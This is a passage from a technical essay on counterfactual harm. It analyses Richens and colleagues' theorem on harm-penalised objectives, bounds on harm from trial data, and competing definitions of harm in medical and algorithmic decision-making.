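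Theorem 4 extends the result to every factual objective but requires two non-default actions. The proof again starts from independent outcomes, with statistics chosen so that the default and both other actions have the same expected utility. If the two non-default actions are equally harmful there, Lemma 2 gives one environment where the first is slightly less harmful than the second and another where it is slightly more harmful. Both environments have the same statistics, so a factual objective ranks the two actions the same way in both and is strictly harmful in at least one. Worlds A and B use the same idea but change the harm of both drugs. The published construction would keep drug 2's harm at 0.1 and set drug 1's harm below 0.1 in one environment and above 0.1 in the other.

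If the two actions instead have unequal harm in the independent environment, Lemma 2 can't always reverse which one is more harmful. Suppose utility is a quality-of-life score. Patients score either 49 or 51 if they are untreated or take drug 2, and either 0 or 100 if they take drug 1. If each result has probability one half, all three options average 50. Drug 1's expected harm is between 24.5 and 25.5 points under every coupling, and drug 2's is between 0 and 1.

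Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a lottery in which one patient in fifty, chosen at random, gets drug 1 and the rest go untreated. The average score is still 50. If outcomes are independent, the lottery's expected harm is 25/50 = 0.5, the same as drug 2's. A small change in drug 1's harm then makes the lottery more or less harmful than drug 2, so the earlier argument applies to the choice between them.

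### Two conditions missing from the published theorem

As printed, Theorem 4 covers every factual objective whenever utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two other actions. Two counterexamples, which are not in the paper, show that this claim is too broad.

Let J equal 1 for the default action and 0 for everything else. An agent with this objective never treats anyone. Its choice has zero harm in every environment, so no alternative can have less, and the objective is never strictly harmful. Theorem 4 therefore holds only if the agent can't simply take the default. The proof includes this restriction, since the agent chooses either between two non-default actions or between one of them and the lottery, but the theorem's statement omits it. The second menu is odd because a doctor can leave patients untreated through the lottery but can't simply choose not to treat them.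 But it is hard to drop, because in the quality-of-life example, an agent that maximises the average score plus a one-point bonus for drug 2 is never strictly harmful when it chooses between the two drugs alone, whatever their statistics.

Any factual objective that prefers either drug to no treatment is strictly harmful in world A or world B. An objective can avoid this only by always choosing the default, which leaves patients untreated, and 30 more in every hundred then die than would with either drug.

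The other missing condition is that the patient's utility under the default must depend on the outcome. Suppose Alice's default is to keep $80 in cash, so that her utility without the investment is always 80. The harm of an investment that returns y is then max{0, 80 − y}, and her harm-penalised utility is

V = y − λ max{0, 80 − y}.

This is a fixed function of the outcome and contains no causal model, so it is a factual objective. By Theorem 2 it is never strictly harmful, which contradicts Theorem 4 as printed. Outcome dependence doesn't exclude the example, because that condition compares the best and worst outcomes of different actions and doesn't restrict those of the default alone. Any investments that might return more or less than $80 satisfy it. In the proof of Lemma 2, Richens and colleagues dismiss the case of a constant default as a violation of their assumptions, but the assumptions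 as written allow it. If we add both conditions, the proof is valid.

### What the theorem leaves open

Strict harm is a narrow standard, because an action with higher expected utility than every alternative can never be strictly harmful. An agent that maximises the patient's expected utility can therefore choose a strictly harmful action only when two actions tie exactly, which is rare outside constructed examples. A rule that maximises survival and chooses no treatment whenever two actions tie for first place would avoid strict harm while using only factual statistics.

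The problem remains when the drugs' survival rates are not tied. Suppose drug 1 saves 80% of patients and drug 2 saves 81%, with the same harms as before in each world. An agent with harm aversion λ = 1 should prefer drug 1 in world A, where the scores are 0.80 and 0.71, and drug 2 in world B, where they are 0.70 and 0.81. No factual objective leads an agent to make both choices. The same is true for any λ above 0.1. However, choosing drug 2 in world A is no longer strictly harmful by the formal definition.

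Objectives with a hand-coded penalty for harm can also be strictly harmful, even when the treatments do not tie. Take the earlier objective with a penalty of 0.5 for each death after treatment 2, and suppose that drug 2 saves 85% and harms nobody, while drug 1 saves 80% and has a harm of 0.1. The objective scores drug 2 at 0.85 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.775 and drug 1 at 0.8, so the agent gives drug 1, which saves fewer patients and does more harm. The agent makes this mistake for any survival rate under drug 2 from 80% up to about 86.7%.

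Theorem 4 establishes only that a bad environment exists for each factual objective. Richens and colleagues write that agents with such objectives are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes in the environment, but the theorem gives no probability that any of those changes will happen. In the proof's environments, outcomes are concentrated on the best and worst possibilities, and three different actions have equal expected utility. These environments may be very different from the one in which designers trained the system. The theorem also concerns policies that maximise an objective exactly, and a trained system's policy may not. To show that a particular system will cause needless harm, we would have to identify an environment it is likely to encounter and work out what it would do there.

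Richens and colleagues give an example based on a model of how different doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole relieve symptoms. An agent chooses the dose that maximises average improvement minus a penalty for variance. In the original model, variance rises with the dose, so the penalty favours lower doses, which are also less harmful than the most effective one. They then add a source of variation that is large in untreated patients and shrinks as the dose rises. They write that in this new environment the agent chooses a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than the dose with the best average result.

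With the published parameters, whether that claim holds depends on how the hidden factors are arranged. The most effective dose is about 19.3 mg a day, and an agent with a very strong dislike of variance would choose about 16.7 mg. If the added variation comes from a separate hidden factor, as in the paper's equation, the expected harm is about 0.56 points on the symptom scale at the lower dose and 0.88 at the higher one, so the lower dose is less harmful and the claim fails. If a single hidden factor drives all the variation, as the paper's general formula for harm assumes, the figures are about 0.14 and 0.10, and the claim holds. Every dose has the same distribution of outcomes in both versions, so a trial of every dose could not settle whether the agent's choice was strictly harmful.

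### Fairness tests that use only joint statistics

Researchers studying algorithmic discrimination met an obstacle of the same form several years earlier. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call a fairness measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of a person's group, the person's actual outcome, and the prediction or score. Their own criterion, equalised odds, is oblivious. It requires the prediction to be independent of group among people with the same actual outcome. For example, a lender must approve the same share of reliable borrowers in every group.

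Two scenarios, described here as two lenders, show the limits of measures computed from outcome statistics. Applicants belong to one of two equally large groups, coded +1 and −1, and repayment is coded +1 for yes and −1 for no. At the first lender, about 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. Each applicant has a financial record equal to the repayment code plus normally distributed noise. The most accurate score adds the applicant's group code to the record, so two people with identical records get different scores if they belong to different groups.

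The second lender looks only at wealth. One group is richer than the other, but the probability of repayment depends on wealth alone, so wealth itself is the most accurate score. Hardt and his co-authors choose the distribution of wealth so that group, repayment and score have exactly the same joint distribution as at the first lender. Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result for both scores. Both fail equalised odds, although many people would object only to the first. The first lender can satisfy equalised odds by dropping the group code and using the record, but the second has to subtract the group code from each applicant's wealth, which means treating equally wealthy people differently.

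Adding columns to the data doesn't help by itself. In a table of group code, record and wealth, wealth would equal the sum of the other two, and either causal account would fit. Hardt and colleagues conclude that choosing between the accounts requires assumptions about what the features mean or what causes what.

The two lenders are still easier to tell apart than worlds A and B, which no randomised trial could distinguish, however many patients took part. If wealth causes repayment at the second lender, giving some applicants money in an experiment would raise their repayment rate. At the first lender, the record results from whether the person is someone who repays, so changing the record would not affect repayment.

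### The causal hierarchy theorem

Both examples show a gap between the levels of seeing, doing and imagining. The two lenders agree on everything we can see but differ in what an intervention would do. Worlds A and B agree on the effect of every intervention and differ only at the level of imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps exist for almost every structural causal model, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. For a typical model, there is another that agrees with it on every question at a lower level but disagrees on some question at a higher one. Their proof covers models with finitely many variables and values and no causal loops, and the exceptions form a set of measure zero.

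Bareinboim and colleagues connect the theorem to philosopher Nancy Cartwright's saying "no causes-in, no causes-out" and point out that more data or computing power makes no difference. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar conclusion using a different notion of rarity. They prove that substantial causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligible in a precise topological sense.

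These results complement Theorem 4. The hierarchy theorem applies to nearly every environment, but it doesn't identify which higher-level question goes unanswered, and it doesn't involve utilities or decisions. Richens and colleagues identify a specific question, how much harm each action causes, and show that the answer can reverse which choice is right, but they use environments built for the purpose.

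Suppose an agent must choose between two drugs, and the outcome is survival. The survival rates nearly always leave a drug's harm undetermined, except when the rate with the drug or without it is exactly 0 or 1. Whether this affects the decision depends on how large the harm could be and how much the agent cares about it. For example, if 50% of patients survive untreated, 95% survive with the first drug, and 80% survive with the second, the first drug's harm can't exceed 0.05. An agent with a harm aversion below 3 would then choose the first drug in every world that fits the survival rates, so it wouldn't need to know which world it was in.

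## How far data and assumptions narrow the range of possible harm

The limit of 0.05 in the last example comes from a general formula. Let p0 be the survival rate under the default action, p1 the survival rate under the action in question, and h, as before, the share of patients who would survive only under the default. The four groups of patients then have these shares:

- p0 − h survive either way.
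- h survive only under the default.
- p1 − p0 + h survive only under the action.
- 1 − p1 − h die either way.

None of these shares can be negative, so

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

Statisticians call such bounds sharp because the two survival rates can't narrow them further. Rates of 0.5 and 0.8 give a range of 0 to 0.2.

The lower bound is above zero only when the action lowers survival. If survival falls from 80% to 50%, at least 30 in every 100 patients must be worse off. The upper bound holds because an action can't harm more people than die under it, or more than would have survived without it. The distance between the bounds equals the smallest of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1. It is widest, at 0.5, when the chance of survival is 50% both with and without treatment, and it shrinks to zero as the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it becomes certain.

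With more than two possible outcomes, data can prove that an action harms people even when the average result doesn't change. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe imaginary patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. Without treatment, one sixth die within a year and the rest stay infected. With strong antibiotics, nobody dies, but half develop an extensively drug-resistant form and the other half are cured with some side effects. If we score six possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects), both options average 3.5.

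Antibiotics lower the share of patients who end up with latent infection or better from five sixths to one half, so they must leave at least one third of patients worse off. They can't leave more than half worse off, because a cure with side effects is better than any outcome without treatment. Sawant and Stensrud add that bounds for such outcomes are often uninformative without assumptions that no data can test.

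### Penalising the worst case

An agent that doesn't know the causal model can still be cautious by assuming the worst. Richens and colleagues suggest replacing the harm in the harm-penalised utility with its upper bound, which they credit to Tian and Pearl (2000). When only survival matters, an action then scores

p1 − λ × min(p0, 1 − p1),

and the default scores p0, because its harm is zero by definition. If an action scores higher than the default, its gain in survival exceeds λ times the upper bound, and therefore λ times the true harm. The gain equals benefit minus harm, so the benefit is at least 1 + λ times the harm under every coupling that fits the data.

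This guarantee can lead an agent to withhold a beneficial treatment. In the two-treatment example, both drugs score 0.8 − 0.2λ and no treatment scores 0.5. An agent with λ above 1.5 therefore gives neither drug, although treatment 1 harms nobody and saves 30 in every 100 patients.

The guarantee also covers only comparisons with the default. The cautious score depends only on survival rates, so it is a factual objective and gives the two drugs the same value. With a yes-or-no outcome, the score always rises with p1, so it ranks the drugs exactly as an agent indifferent to harm would. The penalty can change whether the agent treats a patient, but not which drug it prefers. If treatment 2 saved 81% of patients, the cautious agent would prefer it to treatment 1 at every λ.

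(A related formula in the paper's appendix, for the harm of a single death, has its ratio upside down. It would cap the harm of a death after treatment 2 at 0.4, although that harm is 1 if only robust patients have the allergy.)

### Measuring more about each patient

Suppose a blood test could show who is robust before treatment. All robust patients survive untreated, so their p0 is 1, and both bounds equal their death rate under the drug. That rate is zero for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. Patients who aren't robust all die untreated, so no drug can harm them. Since each group makes up half the population, the harm is exactly 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2.

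The test result is now part of the context x, and worlds A and B no longer have the same factual statistics. An agent that maximises survival within each group does better than either treatment alone. It leaves robust patients untreated (or gives them treatment 1, which is just as good) and gives treatment 2 to everyone else. This saves 90% of patients and harms nobody, even though the agent's objective includes no penalty for harm.

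An imperfect test narrows the range of possible harm but does not reduce it to a single value. The figures below are calculated assuming that the test is equally accurate for robust and other patients and that its errors are unrelated to resistance or allergy.

| What the data contain | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rates only | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| A test that is right 90% of the time | 0 to 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
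| A test that is right 95% of the time | 0 to 0.035 | 0.075 to 0.125 |
| A perfect test | 0 | 0.1 |

Once the test is right more than about 92% of the time, the two ranges no longer overlap, so the data prove that treatment 2 does more harm.

*What's the Harm?* proves the general rule behind these figures. If p0(x) and p1(x) are the survival rates among patients with characteristics x, the sharp bounds are the averages, over all patients, of

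max(0, p0(x) − p1(x)) and min(p0(x), 1 − p1(x)).

Splitting patients into finer groups never widens the range of possible harm. But the data determine the harm exactly only if, in almost every group, all patients have the same outcome under at least one of the two actions. The perfect test meets this condition because a patient's robustness determines their outcome without treatment, but few real measurements predict an outcome that well.

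A characteristic may separate patients who differ greatly in harm without narrowing the bounds. Wu and Wang describe two groups in which treatment raises survival from 40% to 60%. In one group the treatment harms nobody, and in the other it harms 30% of patients. Both groups have the same survival rates, so the possible harm ranges from 0% to 40% whether or not we know which group a patient belongs to.

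*What's the Harm?* simulates patients with seven characteristics and varies how well these predict the outcome. The range of possible harm is 0 to 0.5 when the characteristics predict nothing, and it shrinks towards a single value, 0.25, as they become more informative. The paper then analyses a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public provider, or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they found work within six months.

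Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have raised employment slightly on average. The lower bound on harm was zero when the analysis left out personal characteristics. Including them, though they were only somewhat informative, raised both the lower bound and its confidence limit above zero, so some people who would have found work with private counselling would not have found it with public counselling. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

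If we estimate a lower bound on harm by dividing a trial into many small groups, treatment will look worse in some of them by chance, and adding up those apparent losses would suggest harm even where there is none. *What's the Harm?* avoids this by using one part of the data to pick out the groups that seem to do worse and another part to measure their loss. The average loss in any set of people chosen this way is a valid lower bound, so choosing the groups poorly only weakens the bound.

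The lower bound only reflects harm that shows up in group averages. A policy that gives each group the treatment with the better average result causes no such harm, so its lower bound is always zero. Data of this kind can therefore show that a crude policy harms people, but not that the best policy based on the same characteristics does.

### Adding records of what patients chose

Patients' decisions can carry some of the same information as a test. Suppose treatment 2 is freely available and people have a rough sense of how ill they are. Forty-five of every 50 robust patients decline the drug, and 45 of every 50 others take it. An analyst who knows nothing about robustness sees that 40 of the 50 people who took the drug survived, compared with 45 of the 50 who declined it. On their own, these records make the drug look harmful, because healthier people avoided it.

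A randomised trial supplies the missing figures. If no one takes the drug, 50 of every hundred people survive. Since 45 of those are among the people who decline it, only 5 of the people who take the drug would have survived without it. If everyone takes it, 20 of every hundred die. Ten of those deaths are among the people who choose the drug, so it would kill 10 of the people who decline.

Only 5 of the people who decline die untreated, so at least 5 of those 10 would have lived. At most, the drug harms all 10 of them and the 5 takers who would have survived anyway. The harm of treatment 2 is therefore between 0.05 and 0.15, the same range as with a test that is right 90% of the time. The ranges are the same because a patient's choice works as one more characteristic, and here it matches robustness 90% of the time.

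Tian and Pearl derived sharp bounds of this kind, and Mueller and Pearl argued in 2023 for using them in individual treatment decisions. The method requires that the trial and the records describe the same population and that the drug works equally well whether people choose it or a trial assigns it. People's choices must also be related to the outcome, because records of choices made by coin flip would add nothing to the trial.

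Several trials may help in a similar way. Wu and Wang report that Wu and Mao (2026) recover the full joint distribution of potential outcomes for a binary treatment by combining experiments, provided the outcome has finitely many values. Since trials in a single population can't distinguish world A from world B, a result like this must also depend on an assumption that links the studies.

### Assumptions that select a coupling

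When the data cannot narrow the range of possible harm any further, analysts often assume a coupling. The simplest such assumption is monotonicity, which holds that the treatment leaves nobody worse off and so sets harm to zero. This is correct for treatment 1 and wrong for treatment 2, but the survival rates do not reveal the mistake. Data can refute monotonicity only when the lower bound on harm is above zero, as in the French experiment.

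A weaker assumption is that people who would do well under one action tend to do well under the other. Wu and Wang note that for a yes-or-no outcome, the correlation ρ between the two potential outcomes is enough to fix the joint distribution. With survival rates of 0.5 and 0.8, the harm is 0.1 − 0.2ρ, where ρ can range from −0.5 to 0.5. Assuming only that ρ isn't negative halves the upper bound, from 0.2 to 0.1. Wu and Wang say this assumption is often reasonable in practice. It holds for both drugs in the example, but it doesn't show which is more harmful.

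Outcomes on a continuous scale need stronger assumptions. Rank preservation assumes that a patient who would be at the 30th percentile without treatment would also be at the 30th percentile with it. This fixes the whole coupling of treated and untreated outcomes. When utility equals the outcome, it also gives the lowest expected harm that the data allow. To see why, suppose one patient would do better than another without treatment but worse with it. Swapping their treated outcomes restores the order and never increases their combined loss from treatment.

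Another such assumption, common in structural causal models, is that the same random term enters the outcome under every action. This assumption can determine almost all of the harm, but it can look like a technical convenience because it does not affect any factual statistic.

### The aripiprazole dose model

Richens and colleagues' study of aripiprazole shows how much can depend on that choice. They report that a dose below the most effective one reduces harm by 90% while lowering the average effect by only 2%. The dose curve comes from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which pooled five trials of the drug. The trials measured improvement on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which adds up scores for 30 symptoms. At the most effective dose, 19.3 mg a day, the average gain over placebo is 10.4 points.

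In the model, a patient's improvement at dose a is

Y = θ1 a + θ2 f(a) + ε.

The function f makes the dose-response curve nonlinear, the random coefficients θ1 and θ2 determine how strongly the drug works, and ε is residual noise. Richens and colleagues give each patient the same ε at every dose. When they subtract the outcome at one dose from the outcome at zero, ε cancels, so harm can arise only from variation in θ1 and θ2.

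With the published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is then about 0.005 points. At about 16.3 mg, the effect is 2% smaller and the expected harm is about 0.0005 points, which reproduces the headline result. Lowering the dose therefore reduces average improvement by 0.2 points and expected harm by less than 0.005 points.

The noise that cancels when a patient has the same ε at every dose is large. Within the arms of the five trials, the standard deviation of patients' improvement ranged from about 18 to 29 points. Drawing a new ε for each dose keeps the outcome statistics the same but greatly changes the harm. The table assumes a residual standard deviation of 25 points and includes cases in which the noise at the chosen dose and at zero is correlated but not identical.

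| Residual noise at the two doses | Harm at 19.3 mg (points) | Harm at 16.3 mg (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, as in the paper | 0.0053 | 0.0005 |
| Correlation 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| Correlation 0.9 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Independent | 9.60 | 9.64 |

A correlation of 0.99 is enough to cut the reduction in harm from 90% to about half. At 0.9, giving up 2% of the effect reduces harm by only 2%, and with independent noise the lower dose is slightly more harmful. The choice of coupling also affects whether to treat at all. With independent noise, an agent with a harm aversion above about 1.1 would withhold the drug from everyone, whereas the paper recommends doses for agents with a harm aversion of 10 and 100. Across all couplings that fit the outcome distributions, harm at 19.3 mg ranges from practically zero to about 15 points.

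Assuming independent noise is probably too pessimistic. Some of the variation between patients comes from lasting differences, such as how ill they were initially, and would be much the same at any dose. Some may be measurement error, which does not harm patients. But assuming that the noise is identical at every dose is also extreme, and the 90% figure depends on that assumption.

The variation that remains in the published model comes from θ1 and θ2, which Richens and colleagues treat as differing between individuals. In Crippa and Orsini's analysis, however, they differ between studies, not between patients in the same study. Richens and colleagues' harm figure therefore reflects how much the average response varied from one trial to another, while nearly all the variation among patients cancels out.

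### Deciding with the range that remains

If no defensible assumption fixes the coupling, a decision-maker must choose knowing only a range for the harm. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2024) study this problem in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*. In their framework, killing a patient who would have lived can count for more than failing to save one who would have died, so a policy's expected utility depends on the coupling. They choose the policy that minimizes the largest possible loss relative to a comparison policy.

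The recommendation can depend heavily on the comparison policy. If a drug raises survival from 50% to 80% and must be given to everyone or nobody, treating everyone changes the harm-penalised utility by 0.3 − λh, where h can be anything from 0 to 0.2.

If the baseline is never treating, the rule recommends the drug only if this change is positive even at h = 0.2, which requires λ below 1.5, the same threshold as for the cautious objective. If the baseline is always treating, the rule recommends the drug at every λ, because giving it matches the baseline, while withholding it could lose 0.3. If the baseline is whichever option is better in the true world, treating could lose up to 0.2λ − 0.3 and withholding up to 0.3, so the rule recommends the drug when λ is below 3. At λ = 2, a doctor who compares with never treating would therefore withhold the drug, and one who compares with the better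 option would give it, although they have the same data and the same harm aversion.

Better data reduce the room for such disagreement. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a decision-maker who knows the complete distribution of the data and judges each action by its worst expected payoff across all populations consistent with that distribution. The theory allows the payoff to depend on all of a person's potential outcomes, so it covers harm-penalised utility, though it isn't specifically about harm.

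Rosenthal proves that one kind of data always guarantees at least as good a result as another if and only if it reveals every difference between populations that the other reveals. Survival rates split by a robustness test meet this condition relative to overall survival rates, because combining the groups gives the overall rates. With λ = 1 and the same treatment for everyone, the best guaranteed score is 0.6 from survival rates alone, 0.73 with a test that is right 90% of the time, and 0.8 with a perfect test. The theorem applies only to the guaranteed result. More data can still lead to a worse actual choice if they raise the worst case of a mediocre drug above that of a better drug whose harm remains uncertain.

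## Whether the hidden difference is harm, and whether it should count

All these methods are meant to estimate how much worse off an action leaves people than the default would have. Some critics agree that decision-makers should avoid harm but define harm differently. Others argue that a quantity no trial can measure should not influence how doctors treat patients. If they are right, ignoring that quantity is not a flaw in an objective.

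### The choice of default action

Changing the default changes the results of the two-treatment example. The table uses the eight patient types from the original model and shows how many patients in every hundred would die under each option but survive under the default.

| Default action | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
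| Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |

If treatment 2 is already standard care, treatment 1 becomes the strictly harmful choice, even though the patients and drugs are the same as before. Both treatments save 80 of every 100 patients, but switching to treatment 1 would kill 16 whom treatment 2 would have saved, and save 16 others.

Richens and colleagues accept this dependence and illustrate it with a standard puzzle in which Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs he would have enjoyed. If Alice owes him nothing, the natural default is to give nothing, so she has only failed to benefit him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so she harms him by keeping them.

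A person's duties don't always determine the default, though. In another example from Richens and colleagues, a doctor follows guidelines that prescribe treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm. But they set the default to no treatment, because they take the question to be about what the drug did to the patient. So two people who agree on the causal model and on every utility can still disagree about which of two equally effective drugs is needlessly harmful, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

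The argument from worlds A and B also depends on which action is the default. Taking the default action is never strictly harmful, so if drug 1 were the default in both worlds, an agent could avoid strict harm by always giving it.

### Actual causation and a default utility

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being used as the standard for the case at hand. They say an action harms a person if it leaves her below that level and caused this outcome rather than a better one. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they measure the harm as the gap between her actual utility and either the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. If several alternatives would have been better, they use the largest gap.

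Their example is a restaurant tip on a $100 bill, where custom sets the default at $20. A diner with $30 in her wallet who leaves $20 does not harm the waiter, although she could have given more. A diner with only $5 who leaves $1 harms him by the equivalent of $4, since $5 was the most he could have received.

Beckers and colleagues also use a broader notion of causation than the comparison Richens and colleagues start from. It lets us test whether an action caused an outcome by imagining a different action while holding other events as they actually were. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. A simple comparison with what would have happened without the bombing finds no harm, because the refugees would have died anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not attack, the refugees would have survived without the bombing. Beckers and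 colleagues therefore count the bombing as a cause of the deaths and as a harm.

With being cured as the default utility, their definition gives a harm of 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. Twenty of every 100 patients die after treatment 1. Treatment 2 would have saved 16 of them and nothing would have saved the other four, so only 16 deaths count as harm. Treatment 2 also leads to 20 deaths per 100 patients, but all of them count. Sixteen of those patients would have survived with treatment 1 or no treatment. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did, but their deaths count because the drug killed them before the disease did.

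Beckers and colleagues object that, with no treatment as the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They conclude that Richens and colleagues would have to prefer no treatment to treatment 2. An agent that only minimised harm would have that preference, but the harm-penalised utility also counts survival. It is 0.5 for no treatment and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so the agent withholds treatment 2 only when λ exceeds 3. Richens and colleagues also reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be morally acceptable. Under the rival definition, withholding both treatments would harm 46 patients in every hundred, because one treatment or the other would have saved 46 of the 50 who die.

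Richens and colleagues argue in turn that Beckers and colleagues' definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Richens and colleagues say that the officer did no harm, because the first sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so under this definition the officer's decision caused the death and counts as harm.

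The example works against a rule that allows any event to be held fixed. But Richens and colleagues sometimes need to hold events fixed too. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, their basic formula gives a harm of zero, so they add a path-specific version that compares Alice's theft with no theft while holding Eve's behaviour fixed. Users must decide when to apply this version, and applying it to the first sharpshooter would make the officer harmful as well.

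They defend leaving this to judgement with two stories that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob painlessly to prevent Eve from torturing him to death. Many people would say that the first thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not, but a formula that uses only the causal structure and the ranking of outcomes can't give both answers. Beckers and colleagues could give both answers by choosing different default utilities, but this also requires a judgement from outside the causal model.

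The default utility can be as contestable as the default action. Beckers and colleagues compare a medicine that keeps a patient stable, at a utility of 0.5, with surgery that usually restores full health, at a utility of 1, but sometimes kills. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, their definition gives the medicine an expected harm of 0.45 and surgery 0.05. If the patient has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine's harm falls to zero and surgery's stays at 0.05, so minimising harm now favours the medicine. (The paper gives 0.5 and 0.1 for the first case, apparently because it compares every result with full health instead of with the available alternative. The ranking is the same.)

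### Which definitions face the same problem

Survival rates do not determine harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition either. The 16% figure for treatment 1 depends on how many patients who died under it would have survived under treatment 2, which involves two potential outcomes for the same patient. If treatment 1 failed only in people allergic to treatment 2, its harm would be zero, and both survival rates would still be 80%.

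Even the joint distribution of survival under all three options is not enough to determine the harm of treatment 2. Four patients in every hundred would die under any option, and their deaths under treatment 2 count as harm only because the drug kills them before the disease would have. Post-mortem examinations could reveal the cause of death. If they reliably identified deaths from allergic reactions, a trial would establish the full 20% rate of harm for treatment 2, but the harm of treatment 1 would remain unknown.

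The two-world argument becomes stronger under this definition. Drug 1 harms 16% of patients in world A and 20% in world B, and drug 2 does the reverse. Leaving patients untreated harms 46% of them in both worlds and saves fewer lives, so an agent can no longer avoid strict harm by treating no one. Whichever of the three options a factual objective recommends is strictly harmful in at least one world.

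Other definitions of harm avoid the problem because they don't depend on what would otherwise have happened to the same person. Richens and colleagues describe an event-based account, on which a person suffers harm when she loses some basic good, such as health. A record of her condition before and after would show the loss. They object that this account can't distinguish a death caused by a doctor from one caused by a disease, which is the distinction the original example was meant to draw. Any definition that distinguishes them needs information about causes that survival rates do not contain.

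### Harm as a lower expected utility

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, propose a definition that a trial can apply directly. They call a utility interventionist if it depends only on the treatment given and the outcome that follows, and counterfactual if it also depends on the outcome under another treatment. With μ as an interventionist utility and l as the patient's relevant features, a treatment is harmful in the interventionist sense if

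E[μ(Y_1, 1) | l] < E[μ(Y_0, 0) | l].

This definition counts a treatment as harmful if the patient's expected utility is lower with it than without it. Relevant features are characteristics that the doctor can measure before treatment and for which the doctor knows which option does better on average. Neither drug is harmful by this definition in world A or world B, since each raises survival from 50% to 80%.

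Sarvet and Stensrud cite the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who identify "first, do no harm" with a principle of non-maleficence that covers imposing risks as well as inflicting injuries. When outcomes are uncertain, a doctor violates this principle by departing from a standard of due care. Modern medicine often accepts several treatments as meeting that standard, typically because trials have found one no worse than another on average. A doctor can therefore meet the standard with a treatment that leaves some patients worse off than they would otherwise have been. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that if meeting the standard is the same as doing no harm, harm in the Hippocratic sense can't be counterfactual harm.

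A doctor who follows the standard of care is not negligent, but may still have harmed a patient who dies of an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug. Interventionist harm evaluates the decision using what the doctor knew at the time, so it doesn't establish whether the drug killed the patient.

The interventionist verdict also changes with the doctor's information. If a test for robustness becomes available, giving treatment 2 to a patient who tests positive is harmful in the interventionist sense, because it lowers her chance of survival from 100% to 80%. Before the test was available, giving her the same treatment was not harmful in this sense. This dependence on information is reasonable for a standard of conduct, since doctors can act only on what they know, but it is odd for an account of what happened to the patient.

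### The objection from unobservability

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000) that causal inference can do without potential outcomes. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he calls the counterfactual approach to choosing whom to treat "utterly meaningless". He and Stephen Senn set out the case against this approach in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*.

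1. A doctor can act only on the patient's measured characteristics and on how similar patients fared under each option.
2. The patient's two potential outcomes are never both observable, before or after treatment, and trials provide no information about how they go together.
3. An unmeasured characteristic should not change the decision. If the doctor doesn't know its value, averaging over the possible values gives back the overall recovery rates.
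4. The pair of potential outcomes is such an unmeasured characteristic, so the doctor should again use the overall recovery rates.
5. Any other rule based on the same information will lead to fewer recoveries, or at best the same number.

The last step follows from a simple sum. If patient i recovers with probability p_i when treated and q_i when untreated, the expected number of recoveries is

Σ q_i over all patients + Σ (p_i − q_i) over treated patients.

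The total is highest when the doctor treats everyone for whom p_i exceeds q_i. If doses are scarce, they should go to the patients with the largest differences. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how a rule that gives up recoveries could be ethical.

The sum is correct, but both it and the fourth step assume that only recoveries matter. If utility depends only on the actual outcome, averaging over the pair of potential outcomes gives the overall recovery rates. If a death caused by the treatment counts for more than a death from the disease, the same averaging gives the harm-penalised utility instead. The argument will not persuade people who accept that utility, because they have already decided that some recoveries are worth giving up to avoid harm, but it does show how many they would give up. If treatment 2 were more harmful but saved 81% of patients, while treatment 1 saved 80%, choosing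 treatment 1 would mean one more death in every hundred patients.

When the two drugs save equally many patients, as in the original example, avoiding harm doesn't lead to more deaths. Dawid and Senn's ethical objection then gives no reason to prefer treatment 2, or even to be indifferent between the drugs. Their remaining objection is that a doctor who has only the survival rates can't know which drug to avoid.

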